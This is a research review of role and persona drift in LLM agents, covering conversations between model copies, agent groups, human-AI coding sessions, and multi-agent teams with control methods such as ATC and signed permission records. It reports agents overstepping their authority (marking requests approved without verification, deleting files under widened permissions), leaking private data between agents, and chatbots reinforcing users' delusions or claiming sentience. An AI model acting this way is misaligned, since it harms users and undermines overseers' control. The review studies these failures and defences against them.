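
### Mutual influence and attractor states

Luo and Laban's last hypothesis is a feedback loop in which one agent makes a small slip, the other treats it as a normal part of the conversation and does something similar, and this makes the first agent more likely to go further.

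The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), when two copies of the model talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. The report, as quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, described the state as unexpected and said it "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors". Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about the work, reports that even conversations that began adversarially ended this way.

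One suggested explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did, so the warmth builds with each turn. Nobody has established this, and Ko and Geiping call the phenomenon poorly understood.

They tested more generally whether models have such end states. Pairs of agents debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Both agents ran on the same model in self-play and on different models in mixed play. The researchers turned each response into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result would reflect the model's manner and stance more than the subject.

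The self-play conversations started out alike, but each model's conversations then moved into a separate region. This also happened when the agents had no assigned sides. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping also calculated a basin separation score for each model. They took the average squared distance between the model's final responses and those of the nearest other model and divided it by the spread of the model's own final responses around their centre. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The researchers read a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's.

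However, the score can never be below 1 under the formula printed in the paper. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models that ended up in exactly the same region, with equal spreads, would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. So the scores alone are not evidence of separate regions. The diverging paths and repeated runs are better evidence.

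When two different models talked to each other, their final responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model talked to a copy of itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were very slightly further apart.

The influence was also unequal. Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved along the line from its own self-play ending to its partner's, with 0 meaning no movement and 1 meaning all the way. Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and usually drew its partners towards itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but it appears only once in the published list of pairs, with GPT-4o mini.

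Chance can inflate these numbers. If a model's self-play debate ends in an unusual place, its next debate will probably end somewhere more typical, which can look like movement towards the partner. The changes in behaviour are easier to interpret. As rated by a model judge, Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than other models, and its partners did so more than they had in self-play.

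The debates give mixed evidence on whether models keep their assigned roles. Each agent answered a questionnaire about its stance after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards the middle whichever side they had to argue, and some GPT models assigned to oppose the statement became more supportive of it. Grok kept a strong stance throughout. In conversations without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level and did not become steadily more extreme, so the escalation in Claude's self-conversations may not be typical.

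Luo and Laban's data also suggest that the responder affects what the client says. They generated ten conversations for each persona, then checked whether each conversation's closest match, judged by the client's words, came from the same persona. With GPT-4o-mini as the client, the match came from the same persona in 96% of cases when the responder was also GPT-4o-mini, but in only 50% when the responder was DeepSeek-V3.2. Both setups used the same client model and took personas from the same source, so the difference presumably came from the responder. The client did not necessarily leave its role more often with DeepSeek, which may have led the conversations onto more varied subjects.

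### Conformity in groups

Groups put more pressure on an agent than a single partner does. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) put GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with different national identities into groups of five and had them discuss questions about international relations from opinion surveys in many countries. Each agent first answered in private, and the researchers excluded agents whose answers did not match the survey results for their country. After the discussion, each agent answered again in private.

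The researchers looked for three kinds of inconstancy:

- Conformity, in which an agent voices an opinion that suits the group but differs from its private answers before and after.
- Confabulation, in which an agent's final answer matches neither its first answer nor anything said in the discussion.
- Impersonation, in which an agent claims a nationality other than its own, for example by starting a message with "As a French agent" when its role is Brazilian.

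Impersonation is the clearest case of role drift. It occurred in 3.12% of messages when the instructions called for debate, but in only 0.26% when they called for collaboration. This is surprising because the debating agents were explicitly told to stand firm and keep their personas. Confabulation was also more common in debates, occurring in 15.59% of final answers compared with 8.85% in collaborations. Impersonations were counted with a simple phrase search, which probably missed agents that adopted another country's viewpoint without announcing it.

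Most impersonations followed a message that mentioned a country from outside the group, so the agent apparently took its new identity from the latest text it had read. Agents sometimes conformed even before any discussion. The agent that spoke first often changed its opinion because its prompt listed the other participants' identities.

Baltaji and colleagues suggest that a model does not clearly separate its own role from the other text in its context window, so every identity mentioned there affects its answer. This could explain why the agents conformed differently from people. In classic experiments, people give way most often when they stand alone against a united group. In this study, 47% of agents kept their opinion in the final private answer after facing four opponents who shared one view. When the opposition was divided into one pair and two other dissenters, only 24% of the agents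 holding a view alone kept it.

Even when all five agents began with the same opinion, 29% of agents gave a different answer afterwards, so disagreement did not cause all of the instability. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and these rates may not apply to current ones.

### Debates that lose the problem

A group can also drift from its task while every agent keeps its role. In *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), three agents with different expert personas, such as a lawyer, debated a task for seven turns. At the end of each turn the agents voted on an answer, and the researchers scored it against a known solution. The researchers call it problem drift when the answer gets worse during the debate. This is a form of goal drift, measured by its effect on the result. Most of the results come from Llama 3.1 70B.

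Drift occurred in 75% to 89% of debates about writing tasks, such as summaries and translations, and in 7% to 21% of the others. The losses in writing tasks were often small, because the agents kept making minor changes to the wording. On reasoning and knowledge questions, losses were rarer but more serious, because the agents abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Only 9% of drifting translation debates recovered, compared with 45% of those about ethical questions.

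Eight human experts then read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked what had gone wrong. They could mark more than one error per excerpt. The most common errors were a lack of progress (60 cases), poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity (43). The experts found none of the listed errors in 29 excerpts.

These findings suggest that much of the drift came from prolonging discussions after the agents had agreed. In 99% of cases, they first agreed within two turns but had to keep talking for five more. With nothing left to settle, they repeated themselves or criticised details that were already good enough. In one case, though, an agent playing an English instructor introduced a logical error and the other two accepted it without question, which looks more like mutual influence. Becker and colleagues also suspect that the personas sometimes did harm by leading agents to put their expert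 preferences above the requirements of the task. Stronger role adherence could then make the result worse.

The study is also relevant to the fading-instructions account. Under voting, each agent could read only the previous turn and the last agreed answer, yet the debates still drifted. This kind of drift therefore does not require a growing context, although a growing context may still matter for role drift.

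Becker and colleagues tried two remedies for drift on 373 knowledge questions, using the known solutions to decide when to step in. Without help, an average of 49 debates drifted. The number fell to about 40 when a fourth agent gave advice after a bad turn, and to about 36 when the researchers deleted the bad turn and had the agents try again. Trying again with no new information did at least as well as advice, which suggests that some of the drift was due to chance.

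Drift was much harder to spot without the known solutions. A model judge caught 57% of the drifting turns, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. A supervisor who acted on every alarm would mostly interrupt debates that were going well.

### What a human partner could change

None of these experiments put a person into the conversation, so they can only suggest what a person might do.

If roles drift because instructions fade, a person's presence alone should not help much. The person's messages take up room in the context window like any other messages. In the cone model of Li and colleagues, they also reduce the prompt's share of attention because they are text from outside the model. A person who restated the role would help, but so should a script that repeated the system prompt.

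If role drift comes from confusion about who is speaking, a conversation between one person and one model should be more stable, because the person is the user, the model is the assistant, and the labels match what the model learned. But correct labels can give two agents the same benefit without a person. A person who joined two agents' conversation might even add to the confusion if the harness did not mark the new speaker clearly. Luo and Laban describe how their labels could cover more than two speakers, but they tested only two.

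If the assistant-role account is right, a model should seem more stable with a person mainly because its role is usually easier. When a person asks it for help, its assigned role matches its trained habits. A customer's agent dealing with a human clerk would not have this advantage. If the human sounded worried or confused, the agent might be more likely to drift, because it would have a reason to start helping.

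Mutual influence is the strongest reason to expect a person to help, because a person is more likely than a second copy of the model to find a slip odd and reply without building on it. For example, someone who received a page of spiritual symbols would probably ask what they meant.

Even this prediction depends on how the person behaves. Baltaji's agents changed their opinions after just reading who else was in the group, so an agent might also conform to a person whose views it can guess. A person who enjoys the model's praise and returns it would reinforce the same loop.

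## Long conversations between a model and a person

Drift also occurs when a model's partner is human. *ContextEcho* collected 57 long working sessions between people and AI agents, and found that many models answered personal questions differently after reading such a session. Their personas drifted, but the models still correctly described themselves as AI assistants. Other studies suggest that what a person writes can either steady a model or draw it out of its role.

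### Recorded coding sessions

The sessions came from 29 people who had used Claude Code or Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, for their own work, mostly software development but also some research or writing. Nobody had asked them to test the agent or keep it in its role. In the session the researchers studied most closely, the person took 1,242 turns, and the transcript ran to 9,643 messages.

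To measure drift, the researchers gave a model a copy of part of a transcript and asked an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer got 3 if the model said it had no preferences, as chat models often do, and 0 if it simply named a favourite. The tested model also answered after reading meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real transcript.

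On five questions about coding, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session. The researchers describe Claude Opus 4.1, with a gap of −0.05, as a puzzling exception, but it scored only 0.88 after filler and so had little room to fall. A small gap can mean either that a model is stable or that it never had the reserved manner that scores high on the scale.

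Among six models that drifted, the average gap was much smaller on questions about identity (0.09) than on questions about their relationship with the user (0.63). The real sessions also had some practical effects. When told to write a single command with no introduction, four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. But when the models had to continue the recorded task with tools, the real transcript tended to make their next tool call more accurate, probably because it contained the relevant file names and error messages.

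Across the 57 sessions, drift did not grow with length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first message, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap by message 25. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that instructions fade as a conversation grows. Compaction, the replacement of older messages with a summary, also made little difference. The average gap changed by only 0.03 points over 169 compactions.

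The size of the effect is uncertain for some models. In the test on all 57 sessions, the main judge gave Claude Sonnet 5 an average gap of 0.165, but another judge gave it −0.116, which would mean that the real sessions made it slightly more reserved. The result was clearer for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, which had an average gap of 0.47 and drifted in every session. In September 2026, the researchers added newer models, again with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while GPT-6 Astra's was close to zero.

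These results provide little evidence about the person's influence. The 23 models were reading a conversation between a person and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of them may have been imitating Claude's manner. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts of unrelated sessions shifted Sonnet 5 about as much as the real one did, so the effect did not depend on how a particular person had handled a particular conversation. The researchers never compared sessions with and without a person, so their study shows that drift can occur with a person present, but not whether the person made it better or worse.

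### How a user's messages move a model

*The Assistant Axis* indicates more directly which messages cause drift. The researchers examined the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the lists of numbers that give each token its position in the model's internal space.

The researchers instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a poet and a ghost. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five differently worded prompts. They discarded answers in which the model had not taken on the character, then averaged the activations for the rest, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of all the characters to the model's default self, and a response's position along it indicates how assistant-like the model is at that point.

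Changing the activations along this axis changed the models' behaviour. Even when instructed to act as an economist, Qwen normally said it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

They then followed the models' positions through conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Three other models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, simulated the users. The tested models had no system prompt, so the experiment measured drift from their default persona rather than from an assigned role.

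The models stayed close to their usual position when they helped with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the assistant end. Expressions of distress, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. This may be because a request for a checklist resembles the work that developers train assistants to do, and is unlikely to prompt the model to talk about itself.

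The effect could also be reversed. In one conversation, a prompt instructed Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen moved back into its usual range without being told to leave the role. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

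The researchers also developed a way to limit drift directly, called activation capping. If *h* is the model's activations at one layer of its network, *v* is the direction of the axis (with length 1) and *τ* is the lowest position allowed, the rule is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

Suppose the limit is 10 and a response is at position 6. The minimum is then −4, so the rule adds 4 units of *v* and moves the response to 10. A response at 12 does not move. When the limit was applied at several layers, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that assigned them harmful characters, and their overall scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

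In another conversation, a user came to believe that he was developing a new theory of AI sentience. Without the cap, Qwen's replies included "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, its replies were more cautious and did not reinforce his beliefs. But the researchers replayed the same user messages in both versions, so they could not see how he would have reacted to the more cautious replies.

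Capping a model's activations keeps it near its default assistant persona, which may be the wrong role. For example, if a customer's agent already tends to start serving the seller, capping might make it do so more often.

It also doesn't fix every kind of drift. *ContextEcho* pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end after a coding session, but the model's answers to personal questions did not become more reserved, and their score fell slightly. The two studies therefore seem to measure different things, which may explain why coding appears stable in one and not in the other. The axis study looked at replies to coding requests, while *ContextEcho* interrupted the coding to ask about the model itself.

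### When to remind a model, and what to say

If the latest message matters so much, a short reminder should help. *ContextEcho* tested this with an "anchor" of two user messages, each followed by a scripted reply. The first message tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second asks for a bare command and gives an example.

After this exchange, nearly all the models scored close to 3. In a test on ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's average rose from 1.54 to 2.91, and in a larger test the effect was still strong about 100 messages later. Exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content, such as unit conversions, raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16, so any brief, orderly exchange provides part of the benefit. The anchor worked better as a user message than in the system prompt. This is encouraging for human steering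 because a person could type the same words.

However, the anchor nearly states the answers to the test. A model that has just read that it has no preferences will probably deny having a favourite language. The result shows that a sentence can reinstate a rule about how to answer, but not that it restores the model's earlier behaviour in other ways.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* studies in more detail what a reminder should contain and when to give it. One model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and another played the friend. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns. After every four turns, four model judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. The researchers added reminders either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

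| What the student model received | When | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | On schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| A two-sentence reminder of its persona | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| The full persona description | On schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| The full persona description | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| An instruction about specific behaviour | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 |

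Sending reminders when drift appeared had no clear advantage over sending the same reminders on a fixed schedule, and it typically took four or five reminders instead of three. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Once reminders could take effect, the full description slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, the short reminder by 22% to 27%, and the specific instruction by 87%.

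For the specific instruction, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour and wrote two to four sentences about what to change. The comparison used the same 18 items that the judges used to calculate the final score. The instruction therefore targeted the behaviour being scored, so the 87% may overstate how much more convincing the student model became. Some of the decline may not have been drift, since a student who has already described her trouble concentrating may go on to talk about something else.

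The reminders seemed to wear off quickly, and scores tended to fall again in stretches without one. This is probably because the harness deleted each reminder after one reply, whereas the *ContextEcho* anchor stayed in the transcript, as a person's correction normally would. A person could also make a specific correction without using a clinical scale, for example by writing "you've sat through the whole lesson without once losing the thread". But the person would first have to notice the problem, and neither study tested whether people do.

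### A correction that only appears to work

A person who does notice and object may be misled by the result. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an incident involving Paul, a personal agent that ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. Paul received regular automated messages, called heartbeats, that prompted it to check for things to do. In February 2026, its user greeted it on Discord, a chat service. The agent referred to Paul as someone else and said it could not message the user there.

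The failure came from the harness, which included the persona when it started a session but left it out whenever it resumed one. After a resume, the agent could still read the messages it had written as Paul, but it no longer had the instruction to be Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected that the repeated heartbeats gradually made the agent lose the persona. But the agent never failed in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

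He then recreated this fault on purpose. After 1 to 15 heartbeats, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, including all ten that had only one heartbeat. When a conversation with a person, full of references to the persona, replaced the heartbeats, the agent did not treat Paul as someone else in any of 20 sessions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that human conversation protects a role. It doesn't isolate the effect of human presence, though, because the two kinds of message also differed in content, and a scripted conversation about Paul might have worked just as well.

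In the original incident, the user objected, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent started talking normally again. When Fraile Navarro sent the same objection in the 37 failed sessions, the agent returned to normal conversation in only 13. In some of the others, it treated the objection as part of a conversation between the user and Paul that it was not part of.

Even the successful corrections were mostly superficial. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had started talking normally again, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, although some added that Paul was the bot's name. All 17 agents that still had the persona in their system prompt answered as Paul. Fraile Navarro revised the rules for classifying these answers after the coders disagreed, but the results were similar under the original rules,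 which counted none of the 18 and 15 of the 17 as answering as Paul.

A user could also miss the failure if they judged by the conversation alone. When the greeting didn't mention Paul's name, the agent answered appropriately in all ten sessions, but each time it called itself Claude when asked. Restoring the system prompt fixed the agent's identity far more reliably than the user's objection did. The experiments covered only one model and one persona, but they suggest that some role drift needs a repair to the harness and that a human partner may not be able to talk the agent out of it.

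### Real users and simulated users

Researchers have compared real and simulated users on the same tasks, but have mostly measured whether the agent succeeds. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) claims to be the first systematic comparison of the two. The much larger *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong.

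That last difference matters here because an objection is a form of human steering. An experiment with simulated users may leave out many of the corrections real people would make, and so overstate how far an agent would drift in conversation with them. But real users also get confused and change their minds, which could make it harder for the agent to keep its role.

The choice of simulator alone can affect the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent always ran on GPT-4o, but its success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the user. The axis study is somewhat reassuring on this point because three different simulators produced the same broad pattern, but its researchers still call for repeating it with people.

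The nearest thing to a measure of role adherence concerns the user's side of the conversation. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) used the same counselling chatbot with real and simulated clients and measured how often clients made statements that their profiles did not support. The rate was 7% for real clients, 55% for a simple simulator and 47% for an improved one. The real clients' low rate depends partly on the assumption that they have a true profile and stick to it. Even so, the gap suggests that simulated users drift a great deal, and an agent may be reacting to that drift.

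*Reframe Your Life Story* (2025) shows how hard it is to compare real and simulated partners fairly. The study tested therapy chatbots in long conversations with simulated clients and with 200 people. The simulated clients had problems taken from an existing set of support conversations, while the people talked about their own. If a chatbot had kept its role better with one group, the difference in problems could have been the reason. No published study appears to have assigned an agent a role, held the task fixed and compared its role adherence with real and simulated partners.

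### When people encourage the drift

In real conversations, people can go along with drift and perhaps cause it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chat histories of 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had reinforced delusional beliefs. All 19 wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient, and in 18 of the histories the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

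After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These users welcomed the chatbot's change of character, whereas a stabilising partner would have found it odd and objected.

The researchers chose these histories because something had gone wrong in them, so the sample can't show how often this happens. The ratios also don't prove that the user's message caused the reply, since the earlier conversation could have led to both. But the pattern matches the axis study's finding that emotional messages and talk of AI consciousness from simulated users drew models away from the assistant persona.

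A human partner can therefore correct drift or encourage it, and the effect seems to depend more on what the person says than on their being human. Practical requests and specific corrections tend to return a model to its role, while appeals to its feelings or inner life tend to increase the drift. This evidence comes mainly from simulated users and scripted text. It is not yet known how often real people send each kind of message when an agent begins to drift.

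## Planners, verifiers and executors in working teams

A chatbot that drifts in conversation mainly changes how it talks, but an agent that drifts in a working team may also make decisions that belong to another agent. Maliha and colleagues give several examples from tests of office workflows. A retriever, whose job is to find documents, writes that a contract probably needs the finance lead's approval, "so the answer is yes". It should have supplied the evidence and left the conclusion to another agent. A verifier stops checking a plan and starts writing one. An executor says it will mark a request as approved, although the verifier has not confirmed the approval.

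The damage from such messages tends to come later, because the other agents read the shared conversation and may treat its contents as settled. For example, when something is marked as "approved" there, the next agent has little reason to check who approved it.

### How often agents break their roles

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks for building agent teams and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Disobeying the role specification accounted for 1.5% of failures, compared with an average of about 7% per kind. The other kinds included repeated steps, lost conversation history, withheld information and missing or incomplete verification.

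The 1.5% is a share of failures, while the echoing rates in negotiations were shares of conversations, so it doesn't mean that agents rarely leave their roles. An agent that exceeds its authority may also be disobeying its task or ignoring a colleague, so some role violations may have been given other labels. A model judge built on OpenAI's o1 assigned the labels, and the agents ran on models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The percentages also changed between revisions of the study, as *Maat* (2026) points out, so older articles may quote different ones.

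Even a rare violation can hurt a team's results. In ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, one agent ended a discussion without the consent of the agent playing the chief executive. When Cemri and colleagues fixed this, ChatDev's results improved by 9.4%.

The taxonomy also has a limited scope. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that it comes from systems in which the agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, the component that hands out tasks. Some of its categories, such as repeated steps, depend on this shared setup and do not apply to agents that each keep their own context. The 1.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about agents that belong to different companies, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent.

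### How a role contract works

Maliha and colleagues designed a method called Agent Trajectory Control (ATC) to catch role violations before other agents read them. It checks each message on its way into the shared conversation, so it also works with models whose internal calculations are inaccessible.

For each role, someone must supply a description, example messages that fit the role, and rules about what the agent must and must not do. An embedding model converts the description and examples into 16 directions in a space with many dimensions. These directions form the role's subspace. The same model then converts each new message, along with its context, into a vector in the same many-dimensional space.

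ATC gives the message four scores:

- Out-of-role deviation is the squared length of the part of the vector that lies outside the agent's own subspace.
- Leakage is the squared length of the part that lies in the subspaces of other roles.
- The speech-act score adds up a classifier's confidence that the message does things the role does not allow, such as delegating or executing.
- The contract score counts the prohibited things the agent did and the required things it failed to do.

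For example, suppose there are only two roles, verifying and planning, each with a single direction, and the two directions are at right angles. If a verifier's message measures 0.6 along the verifying direction and 0.8 along the planning direction, its deviation and leakage are both 0.64 (0.8 squared), because the same planning component raises both scores.

ATC combines the four scores into what the researchers call role-drift energy:

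energy = deviation + leakage + 0.5 × speech acts + 0.75 × contract breaches

In a pilot study, the researchers used a fixed rubric to label turns from two existing benchmarks as stable or drifted. The drifted turns had an average energy of 1.47 (0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31), compared with 0.36 (0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05) for the stable turns.

The contract score counts whole breaches, so an average of 0.31 means that at most 31% of the drifted turns broke an explicit rule. The rest drifted in ways the rules did not cover. This is a problem for systems that rely on fixed rules alone. *Maat* describes one such system, which checks messages against declared role boundaries when one agent hands work to another. *Maat* says that public testing of the check is still limited.

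Deviation and leakage were strongly correlated in the pilot (0.76). Maliha and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents drift towards other agents' roles rather than in random directions. They may be right, but the two scores partly measure the same thing, as the example with two roles shows, so some correlation follows from how the scores are defined.

### How ATC corrects a message

After scoring a message, ATC calculates what a version that stayed in role would look like. If *z* is the original vector, ATC looks within the agent's own subspace for the vector *t* that minimises

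|*t* − *z*|² + λ|*Qt*|²

where *Qt* is the part of *t* that lies in other roles' subspaces and λ sets how heavily leakage counts. The first term keeps the new version close to the original, and the second discourages overlap with other roles. Anything outside the agent's own subspace disappears. If the role shares a direction completely with another role, the message keeps 1/(1 + λ) of its length in that direction. With the researchers' choice of λ = 0.5, this is two thirds.

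Teams need some role overlap to work well. When the researchers removed all of it, a twelve-agent team completed 69.8% of its tasks, down from 76.4%. In an audit of 100 messages in which roles legitimately overlapped, the correction did harm in 5.6% of cases, compared with 18.4% when the researchers raised λ to 2.

A language model then rewrites the message to fit the target. The executor was about to mark the request as approved. In the rewritten message, it says it must wait for the memory-writer to update the record and for the verifier to confirm the approval.

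In the published algorithm, ATC records a score for the new version but releases the message into the conversation even if it is still out of role. A human manager could reject the second attempt too.

### Results with ten and twelve agents

The researchers tested ATC on teams of ten agents running on the same model, ten agents from five model families, and twelve from at least five families. They compared it with several alternatives, including role prompts alone and a workflow that fixes the order in which agents communicate. The table gives the results for EntCollabBench, a set of office workflows with permissions and approvals. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage of turns that an automated judge rated as in role.

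| Team | Role prompts only | Fixed workflow | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 61.3 / 72.6 | 68.1 / 82.6 | 74.6 / 91.8 |
| Ten agents, five families | 60.5 / 69.7 | 67.5 / 80.4 | 75.8 / 92.7 |
| Twelve agents, five or more families | 59.2 / 67.4 | 66.8 / 78.2 | 76.4 / 93.5 |

Larger and more varied teams kept their roles less well than smaller, more uniform ones with role prompts alone, but slightly better with ATC. An explicit role field in every message, similar to the stated roles that reduced echoing in negotiations, raised the twelve-agent team's role consistency only from 67.4% to 72.6%.

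The researchers also caused confusion about authority, in one test by sending a correct result through an agent that had no authority to act on it. The twelve-agent team then completed 39.8% of tasks with role prompts, 55.2% with a fixed workflow and 68.4% with ATC.

The drop in drift energy, from 0.29 with a fixed workflow to 0.11 with ATC, is weaker evidence. ATC rewrites messages to reduce deviation and leakage, which are two components of drift energy, and the researchers measured drift energy after the rewriting. The drop therefore mainly confirms that the rewriting worked as designed. The automated judge is more independent, although it also read the rewritten messages.

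Task success is the best evidence that ATC is useful. In the twelve-agent team, it rose from 61.5% with a fixed workflow to 71.1% with ATC on MultiAgentBench, a test of general collaboration, and from 36.4% to 44.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. But OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training, and that many of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The success rates on SWE-bench Verified therefore mean little, but the comparison between methods may still be informative because they all faced the same problems.

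The paper's token and call counts raise further doubts. Its settings limit each message to 512 tokens, so the average of 12.4 model calls per task with role prompts could produce at most about 6,300 tokens, yet the paper reports 116,000 generated tokens. ATC is supposed to rewrite every message, which should roughly double the number of calls, but the reported number rises only to 15.2. These discrepancies may have an innocent explanation, such as a different way of counting, but the results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

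Rewriting every message may not be necessary. When the researchers rewrote only the messages with an energy above 0.5, about a quarter of the total, the twelve-agent team completed 71.3% of tasks, achieving nearly half of ATC's gain over the fixed workflow.

### A system that reassigns work

*Detecting and Repairing Role Drift in Multi-Agent Collaboration with Lightweight Protocols* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a simpler system called RoleFix. Each team has a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a tester, all running on GPT-4. In every message, each agent must state its role, what it will deliver and what it needs from the others.

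RoleFix first checks each message with simple rules and sends unclear cases, which made up 23% of turns, to a model judge. When it detects drift, it asks the agent to reconsider. If the agent keeps drifting, RoleFix gives the subtask to a more suitable agent and resumes from the last point before the drift.

On 150 software and research tasks, drift fell from 18.7 incidents per task to 6.1, and the success rate rose from 52.3% to 76.1%. According to the preprint, stating roles and commitments reduced drift by 33.7%, detection by a further 28.2% and repair by another 31.5%. These percentages match the total only if each applies to the drift left by the previous step. On that reading, stating roles and commitments cut incidents from 18.7 to 12.4 per task, which is half of the total reduction. Detection then cut them to 8.9, and repair to 6.1.

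It is unclear why detection without repair would reduce drift at all, unless the agents could see the warnings. The ATC results are similarly puzzling. The twelve-agent team completed 59.2% of tasks without any correction, but 69.7% when the researchers kept the scoring and removed only the rewriting.

The two systems' drift figures aren't comparable because RoleFix uses a much broader definition, which also includes duplicated work, contradictory decisions and unproductive debates. If the planner and the coder both draft a design document, RoleFix counts this as drift even if both roles include drafting. Reducing such waste would help a team finish within its ten-round limit whether or not role violations were the problem. The preprint also defines drift through the same combination of rules and model judgement that triggers repairs, so its drift count has much the same weakness as ATC's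 energy.

### Permissions that widen as agents pass on work

An agent can also exceed its authority because the instructions changed before they reached it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, in which a safety rule present at the start of a run gradually stops governing what the agents do. For example, an agent that may only inspect some files might delegate the work to a second agent, which treats this as permission to edit the settings of a live system. A summary might turn a rule against deleting anything outside the login code into an instruction to "clean up irrelevant files".

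An agent that deletes files because of such a summary may be following its role exactly as it received it, in which case reminding it of that role would not help. Li, Ma and colleagues propose keeping permissions outside the conversation, in signed records that the system checks before any critical action. An agent repairing the login code could then write only to the login folder. If a cleanup agent tried to delete a failing test, the system would block the command however the agent justified it.

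They tested part of this idea by checking 4,979 recorded runs for leaks of private information. Filtering only the final answers reduced the share of runs with a leak in the answer from 27.2% to 2.9%, but messages between agents still contained leaks in 68.8% of runs. When they also checked those messages and the shared memory, the share of runs with any leak fell from 68.9% to 5.7%. A person who reviewed only the final answers would have missed most of the leaks.

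However, this test covered only information flow and audit record-keeping, not delegation, so the claim that authority tends to widen still rests on argument and examples. The researchers also worked from recordings, so they could not see how the agents would have responded to the censored messages.

### Anthropic's swarms

Simply assigning roles may not help much. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), swarms of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. The agents shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told them to form teams, another specified the teams, such as programmers, art directors and play testers, and a third made one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

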